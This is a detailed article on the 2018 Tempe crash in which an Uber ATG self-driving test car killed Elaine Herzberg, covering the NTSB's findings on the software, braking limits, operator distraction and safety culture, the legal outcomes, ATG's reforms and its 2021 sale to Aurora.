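# Aurora's acquisition of Uber ATG and the legacy of the 2018 Tempe crash

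## The crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018

The ride-hailing company Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in 2015, with headquarters in Pittsburgh. In December 2020 it agreed to transfer ATG to Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving vehicles that now runs driverless trucks. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Most public knowledge of the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules.

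The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which ATG had added its own automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is hardware and software that, within set conditions, performs the whole driving task, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. With driver assistance, such as lane-keeping, a person is still driving. ATG's engineers were still developing and testing their system and expected it to make mistakes. It worked only on routes ATG had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The Tempe centre kept 40 of these cars.

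ATG put a vehicle operator in the driver's seat because the system would make mistakes. The operator that night was Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44. ATG's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet, a job that a second employee in the car had done until ATG cut the crew to one in autumn 2017.

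### From detection to impact

North Mill Avenue is a divided road with a 45 mph limit. It was dry, and street lamps lit it. Herzberg set out from the median, to the left of the approaching car, at a point with no crosswalk; the nearest was 380 feet to the north. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes when its radar picked her up, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet ahead. From then on the classification came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The NTSB pieced together this sequence from the car's data:

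| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the Volvo's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving up the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving up the left lane |
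| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding up the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the Volvo's path; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed over the last few seconds for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

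The sensors had her in view for more than five seconds, but the software failed to predict where she was going. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, ATG's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The tracking history was the series of places where the sensors had already detected the object.

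Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its history and treated it as new. It couldn't measure a new object's velocity from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the Volvo's lane, but the software alternated between predicting a stationary object in the next lane and one travelling along that lane, neither of which required braking.

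*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the alternating labels cleared the history, and that the missing history caused a bad path prediction, which led to the collision. That is correct, but the timeline suggests a further fault. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had about a second of history, yet it still predicted a cyclist riding up the left lane. The assumed goal seems to have outweighed the sideways movement. Wan and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction in a log does not show which component is at fault, and they propose rerunning such cases in simulation with one component at a time replaced by an ideal one.

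A correct label might not have been enough either. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it tied that goal to crosswalks and made no allowance for jaywalking. It could still have projected a crossing path from her observed velocity, but only if it had continuously detected her as a pedestrian. The failure to allow for jaywalking is odd, because ATG trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

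The software first placed the object partly in the Volvo's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. It classified the object as static and planned to steer around it on the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked.

### Action suppression and the braking limits

ATG worried about false alarms. A developmental system will sometimes detect a hazard that does not exist, and the company did not want its cars to make extreme manoeuvres for nothing. It therefore capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It also capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up or eases off, at 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If preventing a collision required more than either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and went through these steps:

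1. For one second it held back its braking, a delay known as action suppression. In that second the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert that the second had begun.
2. If the danger remained after the second, and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked up to the limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard merely to soften the blow.

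Read literally, this meant that step 2 would rarely apply. An emergency was by definition a situation that already needed more than the permitted braking, and another second at nearly full speed would increase the braking needed. The car would brake hard on its own only if the hazard eased during that second, for instance because the other party moved away. Otherwise, the person in the driver's seat had to act. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing the braking might be reasonable on technical grounds, since errors are normal in a system under development. But it concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

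An idealised estimate suggests that full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car roughly a metre short of Herzberg. The estimate assumes that the brakes respond without lag, that the tyres grip evenly, and that Herzberg is at the point of impact throughout. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from her. Tempe police determined that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9.0 m/s². The stopping distance from speed *v* at constant deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, which gives 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0), or about 21 metres. The margin is too small to rely on, since a lag of 0.2 seconds would have led to an impact at about 15 mph, though that is still far below the actual 39 mph.

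If the car had braked immediately within ATG's limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The speed would have stayed that high mainly because of the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking can increase. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², and the car would have reached her before then. The impact speed is about 35 mph if the calculation starts from no braking, and about 31 mph if it includes the mild slowing already under way for the turn. If the car could have braked at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

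By the same arithmetic, under four metres remained when the suppressed second ended, and even full braking would have taken only about 4 mph off the impact speed. By then, the rule against braking to soften a collision made little difference. But abolishing the delay alone would have achieved nothing, because 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the rule would have required a gentle slowdown from the start. To make a large difference, ATG would have had to change the delay, the rule and the jerk limit together, as it later did.

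### The braking system that ATG switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed City Safety package included a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself to avoid or soften a collision. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever ATG's system took control.

ATG had engineering reasons for disabling the Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB). ATG and Volvo told investigators that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module could not choose between competing commands from two systems. Disabling AEB broke no federal rule, because none required it on the car. The NTSB objected that ATG had removed this layer of protection without replacing all of its functions.

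After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own equipment would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking engaged at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car did not have to stop because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

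These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product, and the model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian function also had a stated limit of 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster. Physical tests partly support the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course, using a standard XC90 at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the standard car "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, and the evidence supports that wording. The standard car's warning might have mattered as much as its braking, since it would have reached Vasquez more than two seconds before ATG's alert.

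### The operator and automation complacency

With the Volvo's system off and ATG's own braking held back, ATG was depending on Vasquez, who was looking down. A camera inside the car recorded her face. The NTSB found that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off, for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, one loop earlier. In about the last three minutes she glanced down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact.

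Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's data show no interaction at the time, and Hulu's records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Tempe's police chief first said publicly that the collision would have been hard to avoid in any mode of driving, as Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) recounts. On the dashboard video, Herzberg emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact, but the camera made the road look much darker than it was. When police returned four nights later at the same hour, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a stand-in wearing dark clothing from 637 feet, though that officer knew what to look for. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable" and estimated that an operator watching the road could have stopped more than 42 feet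 before reaching Herzberg.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. It gave a range because the car was still rounding a bend when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend do not usually scan beyond the lanes they are in. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, when she was just entering the next lane. The estimate seems low, if anything, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a car doing 44 mph covers its stopping distance in little more than one second.

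Vasquez's job was to monitor an automated car, and people are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails. Their monitoring gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Psychologists call this decline automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. Google saw it in 2013, when it let employees commute in prototype self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google stopped the trial within weeks. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds, more than 19 minutes before it hit Herzberg.

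Vasquez was streaming a television show at the wheel, which is far more serious than a lapse of attention, and the NTSB described her 26.5-second look down as deliberate. It nevertheless called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which ATG had no effective countermeasures against. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024) likewise lists over-reliance on one person to watch for hazards reliably over long periods among the organisation's failings. Yet the NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system, with ATG's shortcomings as contributing factors. An analysis on the website Visual Expert criticises this as contradicting the agency's own evidence on how badly people supervise automation.

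The objection challenges the ordering of causes more effectively than it challenges the facts. Someone watching the road would probably have had time to brake, and ATG had designed its emergency logic assuming that someone would be watching. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

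## What investigators found at ATG and what it changed, 2018 to 2020

The NTSB took 20 months to reach its conclusions, and much of its analysis concerned the company rather than the car. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that when the board met on 19 November 2019, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely an ineffective safety culture.

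### Safety culture and safety management

The NTSB defines safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies, of individuals and groups, that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety. Attitudes are hard to inspect, so the investigators looked for the things that normally support a good culture, such as written procedures, checks that people follow them, and staff who know how to manage risk. They sorted the evidence using the idea of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide method of managing risk that is standard in aviation. An SMS has four parts:

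- Safety policy sets the methods, processes and organisational structure.
- Safety risk management determines whether the organisation needs new controls on risk or must change the ones it has.
- Safety assurance is the continual checking of whether those controls work, and the search for new sources of risk.
- Safety promotion is the training and communication that spread a safety culture among staff.

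ATG had more than 1,000 employees in five locations but no safety division, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety, did the safety manager's job as an extra duty, so the same person ran the tests and judged whether they were too risky. ATG did have rules for operators, including a ban on phones and a limit of 10 hours' driving. Its drug policy called for tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. Vasquez never took one, even after the crash, although her supervisor reached the scene almost immediately. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor in the crash, but the missing tests are evidence that ATG did not enforce its own rules.

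The failures of risk management had a more direct effect. ATG's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so the NTSB counted a pedestrian crossing mid-block as a hazard ATG should have planned for. The NTSB accepted that developmental software would not handle every such case, but it expected other layers of protection to cover the software's mistakes. ATG had been reducing those layers by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, restricting its own, and removing the second operator in September and October 2017.

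ATG told investigators that a new tablet had made logging events simple enough for one person, and that using one operator instead of two allowed it to run more test vehicles. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the task. But the remaining operator now had to watch the road and also log events, which meant looking away from it. The second operator had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver of what the job was. Vasquez probably would not have streamed a television show for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat.

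ATG's safety assurance was weak. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. ATG could not document how often they reviewed it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors reviewing the video caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. ATG dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy made using a phone while operating a vehicle grounds for dismissal.

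The 18 cases are a minimum, because ATG seldom looked for them. They also show that managers knew about the problem before the crash. Cutting the crew to one probably made such cases harder to find, since ATG relied on operators to report each other. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and ATG had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

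The evidence on safety promotion is the thinnest. The NTSB objected that employees did not sign for the phone ban and the disciplinary rules individually, because both were part of a larger booklet. Separate signatures are normal industry practice, but operators learned the phone rule in their first week of training, and a signature would probably not have changed what Vasquez did. Ryan draws on an earlier analysis of the crash to add two pressures that the four-part scheme does not capture well: the push to deliver a working system, and so much test data that lessons came late.

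### Robbie Miller's email

At least one manager had told ATG's leaders much of this beforehand. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who worked in testing operations, sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information obtained the email and published its text. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reports that The Information also checked the email's claims with current and former employees.

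Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. He said that several operators appeared not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

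The email looks genuine. Uber did not dispute it, and said that an internal safety review had covered the same information. The damage rate is Miller's own figure and seems to include minor damage, so it is a poor measure of how often the cars were in dangerous collisions. His complaints about discipline and single operators fit what the NTSB later found. ATG could not have retrained operators or rewritten software in five days, but it could have stopped testing, as it did the day after Herzberg died.

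### The dispute over responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. Poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency at ATG contributed, and the NTSB traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired as contributing factors. Tests had found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment.

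The NTSB's findings are not legal judgments. Under federal rules, the agency does not assign fault or blame, and a statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. People still read "probable cause" as a verdict. In its report on Vasquez's guilty plea, for example, NHPR said the NTSB had found her failure to be the main cause.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but added a statement in which he refused to call the event an accident. He wrote that an accident is unforeseeable, while this crash was "predictable and avoidable", with only the exact time and place unknown. He criticized Vasquez harshly and thought Herzberg bore some responsibility too, but he applied the term automation complacency to ATG's management as well as to its operator. In his account, the tests were going so well that ATG decided it could do without the second person.

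The more predictable an operator's inattention is, the more responsibility falls on the company that relied on her attention. Several scholars go further and object to blaming the last human in the chain at all. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of an impact. One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators made bad decisions partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a key tank.

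Vasquez only partly fits this description. She had a clear view of Herzberg and working brakes, and she was breaking a rule she knew. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) still call her a moral crumple zone, and hold that the term applies whether or not the operator could have helped prevent the failure. That stretches the idea too far, since blame seems unfair in Elish's cases precisely because the operators had so little control. They are more convincing on design, arguing that automation complacency makes people poor backups and that companies use human backups to push responsibility down to their workers. ATG's 18 phone cases support this argument, since they show that the problem went well beyond one careless employee.

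*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) makes a narrower claim, that Vasquez had too little support to bear moral responsibility for the crash. It suggests that two people could have prevented it, with one watching the road and the other keeping up with Slack, a workplace messaging program. This relies on the account of Vasquez's lawyers, who said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone on her knee while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her own phone, and her lawyers' account also differs from what she had earlier told investigators. If the lawyers were right, ATG bears more of the blame, because its own messages distracted her. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the question.

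### The legal outcomes

Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband within 11 days of the crash, so no court considered ATG's conduct through their claim. Their lawyer said only that the matter "has been resolved" (Courthouse News, *Lawyer for Victim's Family Says Matter With Uber 'Resolved'*) and did not reveal the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

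The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had previously worked with Uber, so it asked the Yavapai County Attorney to decide on criminal charges. On 4 March 2019 she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She cited a thorough review of the evidence but did not explain her legal reasoning. The decision, reported by Meyer (2019), came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about ATG's safety culture.

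The conflict ended once Uber was out of the case, so Polk sent the file back to Maricopa County. She thought the video of the collision probably misrepresented events, and advised the police to have an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when.

Maricopa County prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a more serious crime than the endangerment she admitted in 2023. The endangerment offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame, saying a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car.

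The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Brady described the role incorrectly, since ATG had also given Vasquez the tablet to manage. The error made little difference to the case because Vasquez was not using the tablet at the time.

### The six recommendations

The NTSB issued six recommendations, five of them to public authorities and their association:

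- Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. It should require anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and it should evaluate whether the safeguards in those assessments are adequate, including the monitoring of operators.
- Two went to Arizona. It should make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and it should have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.
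- One went to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials. It should tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures.
- One, numbered H-19-52, went to ATG. It should "complete the implementation of a safety management system for automated driving system testing", and this system should include, "at a minimum", all four parts: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

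The NTSB (2019) sent H-19-52 to Meyhofer, who had also received Miller's email, and asked for a response within 90 days.

The emphasis on government reflects how little regulators had required of ATG. Arizona required no application from companies that kept a person in the car, and when the NTSB published its report, other developers could still test there as ATG had. NHTSA's self-assessments were voluntary, and the agency did not evaluate them. In 2020, NTSB project manager Ensar Becic said that only 23 of the 66 companies with California testing permits had submitted one, and that some were "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

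### What ATG changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads in all its locations the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and in May 2018 it closed its Arizona programme and let almost 300 workers go. It carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one. The NTSB described the resulting changes:

| Area | At the time of the crash | After the crash |
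|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and AEB | Off when the ADS was driving | On at all times |
| Emergency braking | One second of action suppression; no hard braking merely to soften a collision | No suppression; hard braking even when a collision is unavoidable |
| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Path prediction | New label erased an object's history; no allowance for jaywalking | History kept; jaywalking a possible goal |
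| Crew | One operator | Two, with the one in the driver's seat free of other tasks |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | Camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate department under an experienced safety manager |

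ATG had cited radar interference and competing brake commands as its reasons for switching off the Volvo's AEB. Within nine months of the crash, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority when. The problems were real, but ATG could have solved them before it tested at 45 mph.

In an idealised calculation, raising the jerk limit alone would have cut the speed at which the car hit Herzberg from 30–35 mph to roughly 22–24 mph, if the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact with the old deceleration cap of 7 m/s² still in force.

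Better prediction could have avoided the collision. When ATG simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which prevented the crash. From that distance the car could have stopped with average braking of less than 3 m/s², well under half of the old cap, so the result does not depend on the new emergency braking.

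However, ATG ran this simulation itself, on its own software. The simulation also replayed the crash that had prompted the redesign, so it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different pedestrian on a different road.

The new camera system addressed operator inattention, which no software update could fix. It sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The chime might have come too late during Vasquez's final five-second glance, but it would almost certainly have sounded during her 26.5-second look down on the previous loop, and her supervisor would have received a report. ATG also began to fully enforce its drug-testing policy and had employees sign the phone policy separately. It gave every employee a way to report a safety concern and request a halt to testing, whereas Miller had needed to write to executives and lawyers.

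ATG resumed automated testing on public roads on 20 December 2018. TTNews' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* gives July 2018, but Uber's statement to Fortune on 11 December, quoted by Corbett, shows that the cars had not yet returned to the road in self-driving mode. Almost a year later, when the NTSB adopted its report, ATG was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. Pennsylvania's guidance did not call for a second operator at that speed, and the NTSB regarded ATG's use of two as cautious.

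The modest scale of the tests also limits what they could show. ATG reported that removing action suppression, a delay meant to prevent false alarms, had not increased them. But a car at 25 mph can stop in less than a third of the distance it would need at 45 mph, so it has far less need to brake hard for something that may not exist.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. ATG moved operator training and operational safety from the operations department to the new safety department, which was independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. In May 2019, ATG told investigators that it planned to fully implement a safety management system (SMS) by 2024. The NTSB judged that these plans and the closer supervision of operators began to address the deficiencies, and in recommendation H-19-52 it asked ATG to finish implementing the SMS.

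By mid-2020 ATG's cars were on the road in Pittsburgh, Dallas, Washington and Toronto. FreightWaves wrote that year that the company had "implemented" an aviation-style SMS, but given the 2024 target, the work was probably still under way. That August, ATG updated its voluntary safety report to NHTSA with details of new safety management procedures and an independent advisory board. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told TTNews that a consumer-focused regulator would have made such reports mandatory long ago. When Uber agreed to transfer ATG to Aurora in December 2020, ATG was less than halfway through its timetable for the SMS.

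## The sale to Aurora and what came with it, 2020 to 2021

Aurora was three years old when it agreed to take over ATG. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led the Google project that became Waymo. His co-founders were Sterling Anderson, who had directed Tesla's Autopilot, and Drew Bagnell, one of the Carnegie Mellon academics who formed ATG in 2015. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) puts Aurora's staff at about 600, half of ATG's 1,200. In the summer of 2020, Aurora had extended its road tests from California and Pennsylvania to Texas, where it concentrated on long-haul trips because city driving has more variables and more ways to fail. It planned to launch trucks first and passenger cars later, whereas ATG had worked mainly on ride-hailing.

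### The terms and the price

Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to the US securities regulator dated 7 December, set out the terms. Aurora would acquire ATG through a series of mergers and pay in shares. Uber would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora and expected to end up with about 26 percent of it. The stakes of ATG's outside investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would bring the total to about 40 percent. The two companies would also work together to launch self-driving cars on Uber's network.

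Aurora announced the same day that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would join its board, and Chapman and Hull reported that Uber would fill a second seat. Urmson valued the combined company at $10 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Aurora to Buy Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicles Arm* (2020). Uber would give Aurora the unit and $400 million in exchange for shares and a partnership.

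The published figures for ATG's own value differ widely because they measure different things:

| Date | Value of ATG | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $7.25 billion | Price at which Toyota, DENSO and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested, including their $1 billion |
| December 2020 | About $4 billion | 40 percent of a $10 billion company |
| December 2020 | About $3.6 billion | The same, less Uber's $400 million in cash |
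| January 2021 | $1.92 billion | Fair value of the shares Aurora issued for ATG, as recorded in its accounts |

The 2019 figure comes from a notice by Toyota's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, titled *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) gives the $4 billion figure and describes it as a 45 percent cut. But Aurora gave the 40 percent stake in exchange for Uber's cash as well as ATG. Excluding that cash, ATG had lost about half its value since 2019. Aurora's own 60 percent was worth $6 billion. *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020) reports that investors had valued all of Aurora at $2.5 billion in 2019.

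Aurora's *Form 10-K/A* (2022) dates the closing to 19 January 2021 and records a price of $1,915.7 million, paid entirely in shares. That is little more than half of $3.6 billion, probably because of the type of shares issued. The $10 billion headline figure seems to give every Aurora share the same value, but Aurora valued each class separately in its accounts. Nearly 70 percent of the shares issued for ATG were common stock, which in a private company is usually worth less than preferred stock because preferred holders are paid first if the company is sold or fails.

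The accounts also show roughly what Aurora was buying. It valued ATG's unfinished technology at $545.5 million, an estimate of what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $1,060 million, more than half the price, as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the assembled workforce. Goodwill is whatever part of the price remains after everything identifiable has been valued, so the figure is not a precise price for 1,200 people's skills.

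### Why Uber sold

Money is the best-supported reason for the sale. Chapman and Hull reported that ATG was spending roughly $500 million a year and would run out of funds by the end of 2021. SoftBank, Benchmark and other investors had privately urged Khosrowshahi for months to rethink the strategy. The pandemic added to the financial pressure by cutting demand for rides, and the Associated Press presented the sale as part of Uber's downsizing afterwards. In November, Tech Brew's *Uber Reportedly in Talks to Sell ATG, Its Self-Driving Division* (2020) had already described Uber as reconsidering its more exploratory projects. Uber disposed of Elevate, its flying-taxi division, in the same week as ATG, which fits a general retreat from expensive long-term projects.

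Slow progress made the spending harder to justify. By 2020 the industry had accepted that even basic self-driving vehicles would take much more time and money than expected.

The evidence that the crash caused the sale is weaker. Chapman and Hull list it among ATG's troubles, next to a lawsuit in which Waymo accused Uber of using stolen trade secrets, and the Associated Press treats it as a blot on the programme's history. Neither account gives it as a reason for selling. Investors also put $1 billion into ATG the year after Herzberg died, so the crash had not made the unit worthless. The crash did delay ATG, however, because road testing stopped for months and resumed only on a small scale. If slow progress helped persuade Uber to sell, the crash was partly responsible.

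### Staff, leaders and advisers

Aurora offered jobs to most of ATG's employees. The Logic's *Uber’s Toronto staff won’t join Aurora as part of self-driving unit’s acquisition* puts the share at about 75 percent. All Global News' *Aurora Offers to Most Uber ATG Employees, Excluding R&D Lab*, a rewritten version of a TechCrunch report, gives more than 850 offers among 1,200 employees, or about 71 percent. Both figures are rough and cover offers rather than acceptances, so the difference hardly matters.

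The Toronto research team was the largest known part of ATG that did not move to Aurora. Aurora made no offer to the team's leader, Raquel Urtasun, ATG's chief scientist and a prominent expert in machine perception. BetaKit's *Toronto R&D team won’t join Aurora in Uber ATG acquisition* reports, citing sources, that Uber gave the Toronto staff 60 days to apply for other jobs in the company.

According to Aurora's accounts, ATG employees who joined the company could keep earning their existing awards of Uber shares for a year, as long as they stayed at Aurora. By the end of 2021 they had forfeited 18 percent of those shares. This is only a loose guide to how many people left, because senior people tend to hold more shares. Overall, Aurora appears to have taken on well over half of ATG's staff and kept most of them through the first year.

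The leadership changes matter more for safety. Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, had been in charge before the crash and had received Robbie Miller's warning. He did not join Aurora, but Nat Beuse, who had led ATG's safety team after the crash, did. *Testimony of Nat Beuse* (Beuse, 2022), given to Congress, describes his nearly twenty years in government, most recently as head of vehicle safety research at NHTSA, before he joined ATG and "further developed their approach to safety". The team he led at ATG was a product of the reforms.

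ATG's outside advisers came too. The law firm LeClairRyan, which carried out the external review of ATG's safety culture after the crash, had recommended an independent review board. ATG set one up in October 2019. VentureBeat's *Uber announces independent self driving safety and responsibility board* (2019) names its six members:

- George Snyder, an aviation safety consultant, as chair
- Jeffrey Runge, a former head of NHTSA, as vice-chair
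- David Carbaugh, a former Boeing test pilot, as secretary
- Shailen Bhatt, president of the Intelligent Transportation Society of America
- Adrian Lund, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety
- Victoria Nneji, a robotics lecturer at Duke University

*Our updated safety report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board* (Beuse, 2021) introduced Aurora's board in June 2021. Although Aurora called the board its first, its original members were the same six advisers who had made up ATG's board. The current version of the announcement also lists a seventh member, the trucking safety expert Karen Rasmussen, but Aurora only welcomed her that October.

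That gave Aurora advisers who knew the history of the Tempe crash and the reforms that followed. It also meant that much of the outside scrutiny of Aurora's safety work came from people who had already advised the head of that work, or his department, for up to 20 months. At both companies the board's job was to review and advise, and neither company said its board could stop a test.

### What Aurora had before the deal

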